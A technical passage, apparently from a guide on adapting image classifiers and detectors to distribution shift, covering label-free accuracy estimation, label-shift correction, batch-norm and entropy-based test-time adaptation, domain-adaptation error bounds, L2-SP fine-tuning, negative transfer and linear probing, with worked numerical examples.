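| TerraInc | camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
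| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | combination of sex and hair colour | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

The overall verdict slightly understates how well the two methods described here performed. ATC passed on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20, including many natural shifts. But the failures include wildlife cameras at new locations, a situation close to that of anyone installing a camera at a new site. On Camelyon17, the models that agreement ranked higher tended to be worse. In CelebA, the test images were of blond men, whom networks confidently label "not blond" because most blond people in the training photographs were women. A network's confidence doesn't reveal that it has learned such a shortcut, and a second copy trained on the same photographs probably learned it too.

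A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the estimated accuracy is right. It helps a team choose between networks, but the ranking would still be perfect if every estimate were 20 points too high. All 29 datasets are classification tasks, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian outputs no box there, so there is no confidence to threshold. Fog could hide half the pedestrians without changing the average confidence of the remaining boxes.

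### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Under label shift, where classes change in frequency but not in appearance, the repair is a multiplication. Write $p(y)$ for the share of class $y$ in the training data and $q(y)$ for its share in the target. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,w(y')}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

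Suppose cyclists were 10% of the road users in the training data and are 50% in the new city. The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for cyclists and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for everyone else. If the network outputs a cyclist probability of 0.30, the weighted values are 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 for "cyclist" and 0.70 × 0.56 = 0.39 for "not a cyclist", so the corrected probability is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.39) = 0.79. The correction changes the answer from "not a cyclist" to "cyclist" without changing the network's parameters.

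The correction needs calibrated outputs, meaning that about 30% of the source images with an output of 0.30 show cyclists. If training used extra cyclists to balance the classes, $p(y)$ has to be the share after balancing.

Counting the network's predictions gives a biased value of $q(y)$, because some of them are wrong. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, remove the bias with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns each true class to each predicted class. If appearance is unchanged, these rates carry over from source to target, so

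$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Everything except $q(y)$ can be measured without target labels. Say the network labels 80% of cyclists and 5% of other road users as cyclists on held-out source data, and labels 42.5% of all road users as cyclists in the new city. Then $0.80q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.425$, and $q$ is 50%.

Solving the equation meant dividing by 0.75, the difference between the two rates. A weaker network with rates of 40% and 30% would require dividing by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share of predicted cyclists would become an error of ten points in $q$. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) lists this amplification as the method's main limitation. If the network can't tell two classes apart at all, the equations have no unique solution. The estimate for a rare class can be negative,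 in which case Lipton and colleagues set the weight to zero. They warn that correcting when nothing has shifted can damage a classifier, and suggest first testing whether the distribution of predicted classes has changed.

An alternative starts from a guess at $q$, reweights the outputs, averages them to get a better guess and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats this as maximum likelihood, with the network's outputs used in place of the true probabilities, so this procedure also depends on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than this procedure, though on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are much simpler than street scenes.

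Label-shift correction can do harm when appearance also changes. Suppose cyclists remain at 10% of road users, but fog cuts the network's recognition rate for them from 80% to 40%. The network now labels 8.5% of road users as cyclists, and the equation gives their share as 4.7%. The correction would then lower a cyclist probability of 0.30 to 0.16, making the network even less likely to detect cyclists in fog. As a partial check, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source images by the estimated $w(y)$ and testing whether their features then match those of the target images, which they would not in fog.

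### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a standard scale. A layer takes each channel (one of the many feature maps computed from the image), subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

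In use, the network takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from values stored during training on the source. If a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 there, an activation of 14 lies two standard deviations above the mean. If fog then turns every activation $h$ in this channel into $0.5h + 4$, the mean becomes 9, the standard deviation 1, and the activation of 14 becomes 11. This is normalised to only 0.5 with the stored statistics, but to 2, as before, with statistics from foggy images. The repair is to run unlabelled target images through the network and store the new means and standard deviations.

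The cancellation is exact only when the shift rescales and offsets each channel as a whole, so it is not exact for fog that thickens with distance. The class mix must also stay about the same. On an empty stretch of road, for example, a channel that responds to people barely varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation can amplify noise until it resembles the response to a person.

To limit such errors, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) mixes the old statistics with new ones from the target images. The old statistics count as if they came from $N$ images, so with $n$ target images the new ones get a weight of $n/(N+n)$. *SPARC* (2026), a study of industrial defect detection, used eight target images and $N = 16$, which gave the new statistics a weight of one third. Of the methods compared, mixing gave the largest overall gains in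 locating defects, but not in deciding whether an image contained one. The gains came mostly from particular detectors and datasets. Using all the normal images instead of eight did not make the results more even, so the small sample was probably not the main cause of the unevenness.

A device can also update its statistics continuously. *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (2025) gives each new window of signal a weight of 0.1%, so the original values lose half their weight after about 690 windows. *FORGE* (2026) applies the technique on microcontrollers, where engineers normally merge the normalization layers into other weights to save computation. FORGE averages the variance within each batch but leaves out the variance between batches. The omitted variance is about 0.1% of the total with 64 images per batch, but it makes up most of the total with one image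 at a time.

Networks with other kinds of normalization, including most transformers, do not store such statistics, so they have nothing to re-estimate. Re-estimating the statistics can also reduce a detector's accuracy, as described in the section on losses from fine-tuning.

### Minimizing entropy

Test-time adaptation changes weights while the network is in use. Most methods lower the entropy of the outputs, $H = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Two-class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Tent, the standard method, reduces the average entropy of each incoming batch by adjusting only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the normalization layers.

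Entropy minimization assumes that confident predictions are more often right, so that sharpening the others mostly moves them toward the correct class. However, the loss does not measure correctness, and a network that assigns every image to one class with full confidence has an entropy of zero. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces when this happens. The table gives the share of images in one class, with each network's predictions before and after entropy minimization.

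| Shift | Class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, hospital 2 to 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue images, hospital 2 to 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet photographs in heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, Tent corrected a mild bias. At hospital 5, the shift had already moved most tumour images across the decision boundary into the normal-tissue region. Minimizing entropy tightened this mixed cluster, which pulled in more tumour images, so each update started from a stronger bias than the last. Tent raised average accuracy over all hospital pairs from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on some pairs accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

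Nielen and colleagues divide each image's loss by how often the network currently predicts that image's class, so that a frequently predicted class cannot dominate the updates. This raised the hospital average to 96.5%. About half of the tissue images in each row of the table show tumours, which suits a method that gives all predicted classes equal influence. Imbalanced data, such as road-camera images with one cyclist per thousand cars, is a harder case.

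Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, found the same collapse in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Tent collapsed on six of the seven models they tested, and where it did, it assigned on average 61% to 96% of the images to a single class. For the standard CLIP model, accuracy on those corruptions fell from 43.7% without adaptation to 23.1% with Tent. Their method raised it to 70.2% by estimating each class's share of the images before any update and then keeping the average prediction close to those shares. It estimates the shares from the order in which the model ranks the classes, because the probabilities are biased. Using the average probabilities instead lowered accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 benchmark from 79.5% to 68.0%.

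The order in which images arrive also matters. In Nielen and colleagues' comparison, the ROID method raised a network's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 31.4% to 46.8% in the usual test, but accuracy was only 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes, when the images came one at a time. Kang and Guo's method needs a memory buffer when neighbouring images tend to show the same class, as they do in video. In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes masks drifting towards whichever class dominates, usually the background, which would mean an empty mask for a network that detects road debris.

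A depth estimator outputs distances instead of class probabilities, so it needs a different objective. In *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, Upadhyay (2025) hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in, assuming that features useful for this task are also useful for depth. Earlier methods of this kind may take 30 training steps per image, which is too slow for a moving robot, so Upadhyay adapts only on frames selected using the network's estimated uncertainty.

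### Self-training and feature alignment

Self-training uses the network's own predictions as labels. *UniDA3D* (2026), a method for finding objects in three dimensions from several cameras, follows the usual pattern, in which a teacher network draws boxes on unlabelled target images and the program discards boxes below a confidence threshold. A student network of the same design then trains on the remaining boxes and the labelled source images.

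Like the automatic labels for the bicycle recordings, these labels help if most of them are right and their errors are inconsistent. In one favourable case, *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (Sairam VCR and colleagues, 2026) adapted a detector to the artificial fog of Foggy Cityscapes. The precision of its labels started high and rose further, while recall grew with every round as the network found more of the objects it had missed. Labels can be less accurate in real weather. *WILD SAM* (2026) reports that a LiDAR detector's labels in harsh weather contained many false positives, which had to be filtered out before retraining. If a detector consistently mistakes snow-covered bushes for pedestrians, a higher confidence threshold won't help, and each round of training will make the detector more confident in the error.

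Labels from a sensor with a different viewpoint are safer because they contain different errors. In *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), roadside sensors supplied the labels for adapting a car's detector from rural to urban roads. The adapted detector reached 76.1% average precision on cyclists, compared with 68.5% for a detector trained from scratch on the same kind of labels. This method requires installing roadside sensors first.

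Feature alignment trains the network until a second network, the discriminator, can no longer distinguish source images from target images using the first network's internal features. Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, used it to adapt weather classifiers from general photographs to street views. For one of these, ResNet-50, accuracy averaged over five weather classes rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. But they used accuracy on the labelled street views to decide when to stop training. A team without labels could not do this and would probably get lower accuracy.

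Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy in some conditions falls. For another network, DenseNet, the average rose from 74.3% to 83.7%, but accuracy in clear weather fell from 78.1% to 64.2%. A third network also lost 14 points in clear weather. Clear weather makes up one fifth of that test but most of the year in many places. Without labels, the team could not measure either change.

### The same images with opposite answers

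Better algorithms cannot remove this uncertainty. Take the image with a cyclist probability of 0.30, and suppose the unlabelled frames from a new city contain many more cyclist-like shapes than the source did. Two explanations fit the same frames:

- Covariate shift: such shapes are more common, but each means what it did before. The probability stays at 0.30, and the best label is "not a cyclist".
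- Label shift: cyclists have gone from 10% to 50% of road users. The probability is 0.79, and the best label is "cyclist".

Any procedure that uses only the images must produce the same network and the same accuracy estimate in both cases. If that network classifies such images as "not a cyclist", it is right 70% of the time under covariate shift and 21% under label shift. A million more unlabelled frames would describe the shapes more precisely but would not show which explanation is true.

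Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the source data and the unlabelled target data together allow just one labelling rule for the target. Determining the accuracy is then as hard as determining the best classifier. Estimation methods therefore assume limits on how the data may have changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), for example, reports 30–70% better estimates of target error than earlier methods, but it assumes that certain properties stay fixed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on such estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change originates. A deployed camera, however, may face changes from two origins at once, such as a dirty lens and a city with more cyclists.

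### When to buy labels

Predicted class shares are the easiest warning sign to check. If a network assigns a quarter of all photographs to "geyser", or if one class's share keeps growing during adaptation, the team should stop adapting and label a sample. The team should do the same if class weights are negative, if agreement points do not form a line, or if source features still don't match the target after reweighting. It is also a bad sign if the accuracy estimates from ATC and agreement fall on opposite sides of the required value.

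Situations that require labels whatever these checks show include a new annotation guide, new kinds of object within an old class, a suspected shortcut such as the one in CelebA, and, given the results on the wildlife cameras, a new camera location. If the network's errors could hurt someone, an estimate that depends on an untested assumption is not enough to justify accepting the network.

A small number of labels can both measure the network's accuracy and help repair it. A hundred labelled images, picked at random and each from a different drive or day, measure an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of four points, whereas ATC's average error on unfamiliar kinds of object was as high as 18 points. Choosing the hardest images instead of a random sample would underestimate the accuracy. Ten labelled scenes recovered most of the performance that Wang and colleagues' German-trained detector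 had lost on Waymo's data. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether elaborate self-training of detectors adds anything once a few target labels exist, and finds that simple training on those labels is hard to improve on.

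## Deciding how much to rely on the old network

A team with some labelled target data can keep the starting network, fine-tune it, train a network on source and target data together, or train a new one on the target data alone. Target data are scarce, and the more plentiful source data come from a different distribution. The best option depends on how much target data the team has and on the difference between the two distributions, which is hard to measure.

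### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained on the source can do on the target. Their result covers classifiers with two classes. Let $h$ be one classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the networks that one design can produce with different weights, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be its shares of wrong answers on source and target. Then

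$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p_S, p_T) + \lambda$$

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often two classifiers disagree with each other on the source and on the target, and measuring this disagreement takes no labels. It is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. If two pedestrian classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on 5% of clear images and 25% of foggy ones, the divergence is at least 0.40.

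The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. It is large when no classifier does well on both distributions, as happens when the labelling rule changes. Suppose 2% of the people in each dataset are cyclists with one foot down, whom the two annotation guides label differently. Every classifier gets them wrong in one dataset or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.02. If the source error is 3%, half the divergence is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the target error is at most 27%.

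The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

For a modern network, the bound is usually useless. The divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers. A flexible design can easily tell day from night, so it can produce two classifiers that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image. Half the divergence is then 1, which puts the upper bound on the error above 100%.

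The terms are also hard to compute. Nobody has an efficient way to find the worst pair, so Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell source from target examples and derived a distance from its error. This underestimates the divergence, whereas a valid bound needs an overestimate. Calculating $\lambda$ takes enough labelled target data to train a good target classifier, and a team with that much data would hardly need the source. Estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabelled examples of each kind adds a further term,

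$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m') + \ln(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, using linear classifiers with $V = 1{,}601$ and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

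The bound is more useful for comparing sources. In the review experiments, classifiers made more errors on clothing reviews when they were trained on reviews of product types estimated to be farther from clothing.

### Weighting old and new data

A team that still has the source data can train on both samples and choose how much each one counts. Ben-David and colleagues analyse the objective

$$\alpha\,\hat R_T(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat R_S(\theta)$$

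where $\hat R_T$ and $\hat R_S$ are the average losses on $m$ target and $n$ source examples. Setting $\alpha = 0$ means relying on the source alone, as a team does when it keeps the starting network, and $\alpha = 1$ means starting afresh. Setting $\alpha = m/(m+n)$ pools the data and treats every example alike.

Apart from constants, their bound on the resulting target error is

$$2\sqrt{V\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n}\right)} + 2(1-\alpha)A$$

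where $A$ is half the divergence plus $\lambda$. The square root represents sampling error, which grows when a small target sample gets most of the weight. The other term represents the cost of learning from the wrong distribution. The table gives the $\alpha$ that minimizes the sum with 100,000 source examples and $A = 0.715$, a value Ben-David and colleagues chose to resemble their reviews.

| Target examples | Best $\alpha$ | Weight of one target example relative to one source example |
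|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 8 |
| 2,500 | 31% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 64% | 60 |
| 3,130 or more | 100% | source ignored |

With more than $V/A^2$ target examples, about 3,130 here, the bound is lowest when the source data is ignored, even if its supply is unlimited. The exact threshold means little for deep networks because $V$ grows with the number of weights, so a network with millions of weights would have a threshold in the millions. The predicted shift towards target data as more of it becomes available is more reliable. In the review experiments, the best $\alpha$ rose with the amount of target data, and the $\alpha$ that minimized an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error.

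### A one-parameter example

A simpler model gives actual errors instead of upper limits. Suppose a network has a single parameter, the average length of a car in metres, and car lengths have a variance of 1. The source estimate $\theta_0$ comes from so many cars that it has no sampling error, but it differs from the average in the new region by 0.2, so its squared error there is 0.04. The mean of $m$ target cars, $\bar y$, is right on average and has an expected squared error of $1/m$.

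Giving the source estimate a weight of $w$ produces the combined estimate $w\theta_0 + (1-w)\bar y$, with an expected squared error of

$$0.04\,w^2 + \frac{(1-w)^2}{m}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } w = \frac{1}{1+0.04\,m}$$

| Target cars | Error, target alone | Best source weight | Error at best weight | Error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 83% | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
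| 100 | 0.010 | 20% | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 6% | 0.0024 | 0.011 |

With 25 target cars, the two estimates are equally accurate, so they should get equal weight, and combining them halves the squared error of the target data alone. With 400, the source estimate should get about 6% of the weight and reduces the squared error by about 6%. In this model, the source estimate is always as useful as 25 extra target cars, because the mean of 25 cars has the same squared error of 0.04. It therefore helps a team that has measured five cars much more than one that has measured 400.

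The calculation assumes the team knows the offset is 0.2. The team can estimate the offset by comparing $\bar y$ with $\theta_0$, but with 25 cars that estimate has a standard error of 0.2, as large as the offset itself. A small sample therefore makes it hard to judge how far to trust the old estimate, even though that is when the old estimate could help most.

### Fine-tuning as a penalty for leaving the old weights

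Fine-tuning uses only target data, so it corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ in the weighted objective. It relies on the source by staying close to the old weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, make this explicit with a penalty called L2-SP, in which SP stands for "starting point":

$$\hat R_T(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

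In the car example, with $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$ as the loss, the old estimate has a weight of $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ at the minimum. The best penalty is then $\kappa = 25/m$, or 1 for 25 cars and 0.06 for 400.

Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. Suppose the team believes, before seeing target data, that the best target weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $\theta_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. When the loss is a negative log-probability, as cross-entropy is, the most probable weights given the data minimize the penalized loss with $\kappa = 1/(m\sigma^2)$. So $\sigma$ represents how far the team expects the weights to need to move. Setting $\sigma$ to 0.2 in the car example gives $\kappa = 25/m$ again.

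A network has many weights, and the target data determine some combinations of them better than others. Li and colleagues approximate the target loss near its minimum $\theta^*$ by a quadratic bowl with curvature $c_i$ in direction $i$. The penalized solution in that direction is

$$\theta_i = \frac{c_i}{c_i+\kappa}\,\theta^*_i + \frac{\kappa}{c_i+\kappa}\,\theta_{0,i}$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the weights move 90% of the way to the best fit to the target data along a direction with curvature 0.9, but only 9% of the way along a direction with curvature 0.01. The network changes where the new data give strong evidence and otherwise stays close to what it was. Fine-tuning without a penalty has a similar effect if it stops early, because training moves the weights along high-curvature directions first.

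The usual alternative, weight decay, penalizes the distance from zero and so pulls the weights away from what the network has learned. Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on photographs. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On a set of everyday objects, it gained 2.0 points with 30 training images per class and 1.1 points with 60. The gain was smaller with more data, as expected from the car example.

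Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, also learned the shape of the Gaussian from the source, so that weights can move further in some directions than in others. They had to widen the Gaussian before using it, because a large source dataset makes the best source weights nearly certain, but not the best target weights. They reported an error of 27% with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, compared with 36% for standard fine-tuning.

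Careful tuning of the standard method removed most of that advantage. In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) repeated the comparison and tuned each method separately. Standard fine-tuning then reached 80.9% accuracy on 1,000 images, compared with the 64% reported before. A plain Gaussian centred on the old weights reached 81.9%, and one with a learned shape reached 83.5%. Gains depended heavily on the dataset. For aircraft models, the plain Gaussian raised accuracy from 40.6% to 51.3% with ten images per class, but the difference was only 0.2 points with 50 per class. On flowers and skin lesions, accuracy barely improved or fell.

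In theory, the penalty should have helped most with a single image per class, but on pet breeds it lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 7.0%. Harvey and colleagues held out a fifth of the images to choose the settings. With one image per class, every held-out image showed a breed with no training image, so the search could hardly find a good penalty, which is a practical case of the unknown offset problem.

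### Where the penalty reading fails

Unlike a 0.2-metre difference in car length, a given distance between two sets of deep network weights has no fixed meaning. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If we start from $\theta_0$, multiply the weights leading into such a unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the penalty treats the new weights as far from $\theta_0$. A small change to a sensitive weight adds almost nothing to the penalty and can alter many outputs. There is also no single correct set of target weights for $\theta_0$ to be near, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of "true parameters" does not carry over readily to deep networks.

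One response is to penalize changes in what the network computes. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests several penalties on changes in the network's internal representation of images. All preserved accuracy on shifted data better than fine-tuning without a penalty, and the simple ones performed about equally well.

The starting point also matters in a way that a prior does not capture. In the car example, training without a penalty reaches $\bar y$ from any starting value, but in a deep network, the starting weights influence which of the many well-fitting settings training finds. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study this in a small network that already has most of the features it needs and must learn one more. They prove that, with $d$ inputs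 and $k$ old features, the number of target examples needed grows with $d$ and does not depend on $k$ if the last layer trains much faster than the hidden one. Learning everything from scratch takes at least on the order of $kd$ examples. The proof assumes that the old features are exactly right and point in unrelated directions.

Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Every method that trained the hidden layer reached almost zero training loss, but test losses differed widely. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged the old features and did badly. L2-SP did well when the penalty applied only to the hidden layer, and substantially worse when it applied to all weights. They add that the penalty could hinder learning if the old features needed small corrections, a case their setting rules out.

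### Negative transfer

Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification*, judge negative transfer by comparison with training from scratch. By that standard, it occurs in the car example when the source gets more than twice its best weight. With 400 target cars, that limit is about 12%, and equal weights produce more than four times the error of using the target data alone. The best weight shrinks towards zero as the source becomes less like the target, so a source given its best weight never does harm on average. Negative transfer in this model comes from overestimating how similar the source and target are.

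L2-SP can lead to the same mistake. In *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), it did worse than weight decay on datasets chosen to differ from ImageNet. On all but one dataset, and for most penalty strengths, the best results came from keeping some layers near their old weights and applying weight decay to the upper layers. This suggests that some layers of a network can be close to the target while others are far from it. The right penalty strength also takes work to find. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) notes that useful values span a wide range, and that high values cause underfitting while low values give poor robustness to distribution shifts.

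Deep networks can also suffer negative transfer without any penalty, when training cannot get away from a bad starting point. More target data does not necessarily cure this. (The next section includes a case measured on radar.)

### How much target data the old network is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the value of pretraining in units of target data. They trained language models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. For $D_F$ characters of fine-tuning data and a model with $N$ parameters, the transferred data came to

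$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \cdot D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{\,0.38}$$

The formula holds only when Python data are scarce. Tenfold more fine-tuning data multiplies $D_T$, the benefit of pretraining, by 1.5, so the ratio of $D_T$ to fine-tuning data falls by a factor of 6.6. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data.

Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python training data was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, and fine-tuning on far more data did not close the gap. They called this "ossification". They had reused the training settings from the models trained from scratch, so better settings might have avoided it.

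Hernandez and colleagues' exponents are for text and code, and other studies use different formulas. The formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) implies that pretraining multiplies the effective amount of target data by the same factor regardless of how much target data there is, while the car example implies a fixed number of extra samples. Hernandez and colleagues' law falls between the two.

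An experiment on airflow also falls in between. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, pretrained a convolutional network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing around one family of wing sections, then fine-tuned it on another family. The network is a U-Net, a type that engineers also use to segment images, though its inputs here were not camera images. With 1,000 target simulations, the fine-tuned network matched one trained from scratch on 3.25 times as many. The factor fell to 1.56 with 5,000 simulations and 1.4 with 10,000. Pretraining was therefore equivalent to roughly 2,250, 2,800 and 4,000 additional target simulations, respectively.

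Before fine-tuning, this network did barely better on the new wings than predicting zero lift everywhere. A team judging by that score would have discarded it. The German-trained car detector's low score on Waymo's data was misleading in the same way. In the car-length example, a bad score means a bad estimate, but a deep network can score badly because it combines useful features wrongly for the target.

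A greater shift did not always make pretraining less valuable. When the new simulations also included a change in the physics, the factor was lower at 1,000 simulations (2.58) but higher at 5,000 (1.86). The choice of samples also mattered. When only the wing shapes had changed, spreading the 1,000 simulations over more shapes, with fewer flight conditions for each, raised the factor from 3.3 to 4.0.

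### Starting afresh

With enough target data and training time, an object detector may not need pretraining. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained detectors on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 labelled photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The table shows average precision for two network sizes.

| Training steps | Smaller network, random start | Smaller network, ImageNet start | Larger network, random start | Larger network, ImageNet start |
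|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

Pretraining appears to add about 3.5 points after 180,000 steps, a usual length for fine-tuning, but the advantage is gone by 540,000. Detectors trained from scratch were also 0.8 to 1.0 points better when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by 75% to count as correct, perhaps because ImageNet teaches a network to name objects but not to locate them. He and colleagues report that training from scratch could match pretraining even with a tenth of the COCO images.

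This finding does not carry over directly to adaptation. A tenth of COCO is nearly 12,000 labelled images, while a team adapting a detector may have a few hundred. The team's starting network has usually learned the same task on similar data, so it should be closer to the detector they need than an ImageNet classifier would be. For example, the car detector that learned from roadside sensors' labels did better on cyclists when adapted than when trained from scratch.

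A team can compare fine-tuning the old network with training one from scratch by doing both on a quarter, half and all of its target sample. The network trained from scratch needs a longer schedule, as He and colleagues showed, and each network needs its own settings, as Harvey and colleagues showed. If the fine-tuned network does as well with a quarter of the data as the other does with all of it, starting from the old network helps as much as labelling four times as much data. If the fine-tuned network's lead has almost disappeared at the full sample size, training from scratch will probably be better once the team has more labels.

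## Choosing which weights to train

Training all of the old network's weights lets it fit almost any adaptation data, including patterns that appear in a small sample only by chance. Training only a few weights protects what the network has learned but may leave it unable to learn anything new. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from image classifiers, so conclusions about detectors and depth estimators are less certain.

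### The last layer only

The least demanding option is a linear probe. The team removes the network's last layer, runs the labelled target images through the rest, and stores the outputs, called features. It then fits a new last layer to these features, usually by logistic regression. With $K$ classes and $F$ features, the new layer has $K(F+1)$ weights. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025) sorted photographs of textures into 47 classes. One of their networks outputs 1,024 features, so its probe had 47 × 1,025 = 48,175 weights, while the whole network had 87.6 million. Training the probe took 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 72 for the whole network.

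A probe can only recombine features the network already computes. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026), a probe on a large pretrained network identified the correct font, out of 394, in 36.6% of images. Training another 147,000 weights inside the network raised this to 97.9%.

Comparing a probe with full fine-tuning shows whether the old features are good enough. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled images each in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. On small photographs of everyday things, the probe scored 78.1% and full fine-tuning 62.4%, so the old features were adequate and changing them on so little data did harm. Full fine-tuning did better on photographed house numbers (88.9% against 41.5%) and on classifying the distance to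 a vehicle in KITTI's images (77.9% against 64.6%).

A network's final features are not always the best to probe. Many recent networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which exchanges information between patches, and a feedforward part, which processes each patch separately. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested 15 pretrained vision networks on 18 datasets. Taking features from inside the last feedforward part, rather than from the end of the block, raised accuracy in 64% of cases. Among networks of one size, the average gain was 2.3 points for an older design and 0.4 for DINOv3, a recent network with much more pretraining, although DINOv3 gained 5.8 points on wildlife camera images.

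The best layer also depended on the shift. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best features came from earlier layers as the corruption grew more severe. They identified the best layers from test accuracy, so a team that chooses layers using its own validation data will probably see somewhat smaller gains. Trying several layers takes little extra work, because a single pass through the network produces features from all of them.

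### All the weights

In full fine-tuning, the team trains the whole network at a low learning rate, first replacing the last layer, or head, if the classes have changed. A new head starts with random weights, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed how training the whole network from that start can damage good features in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

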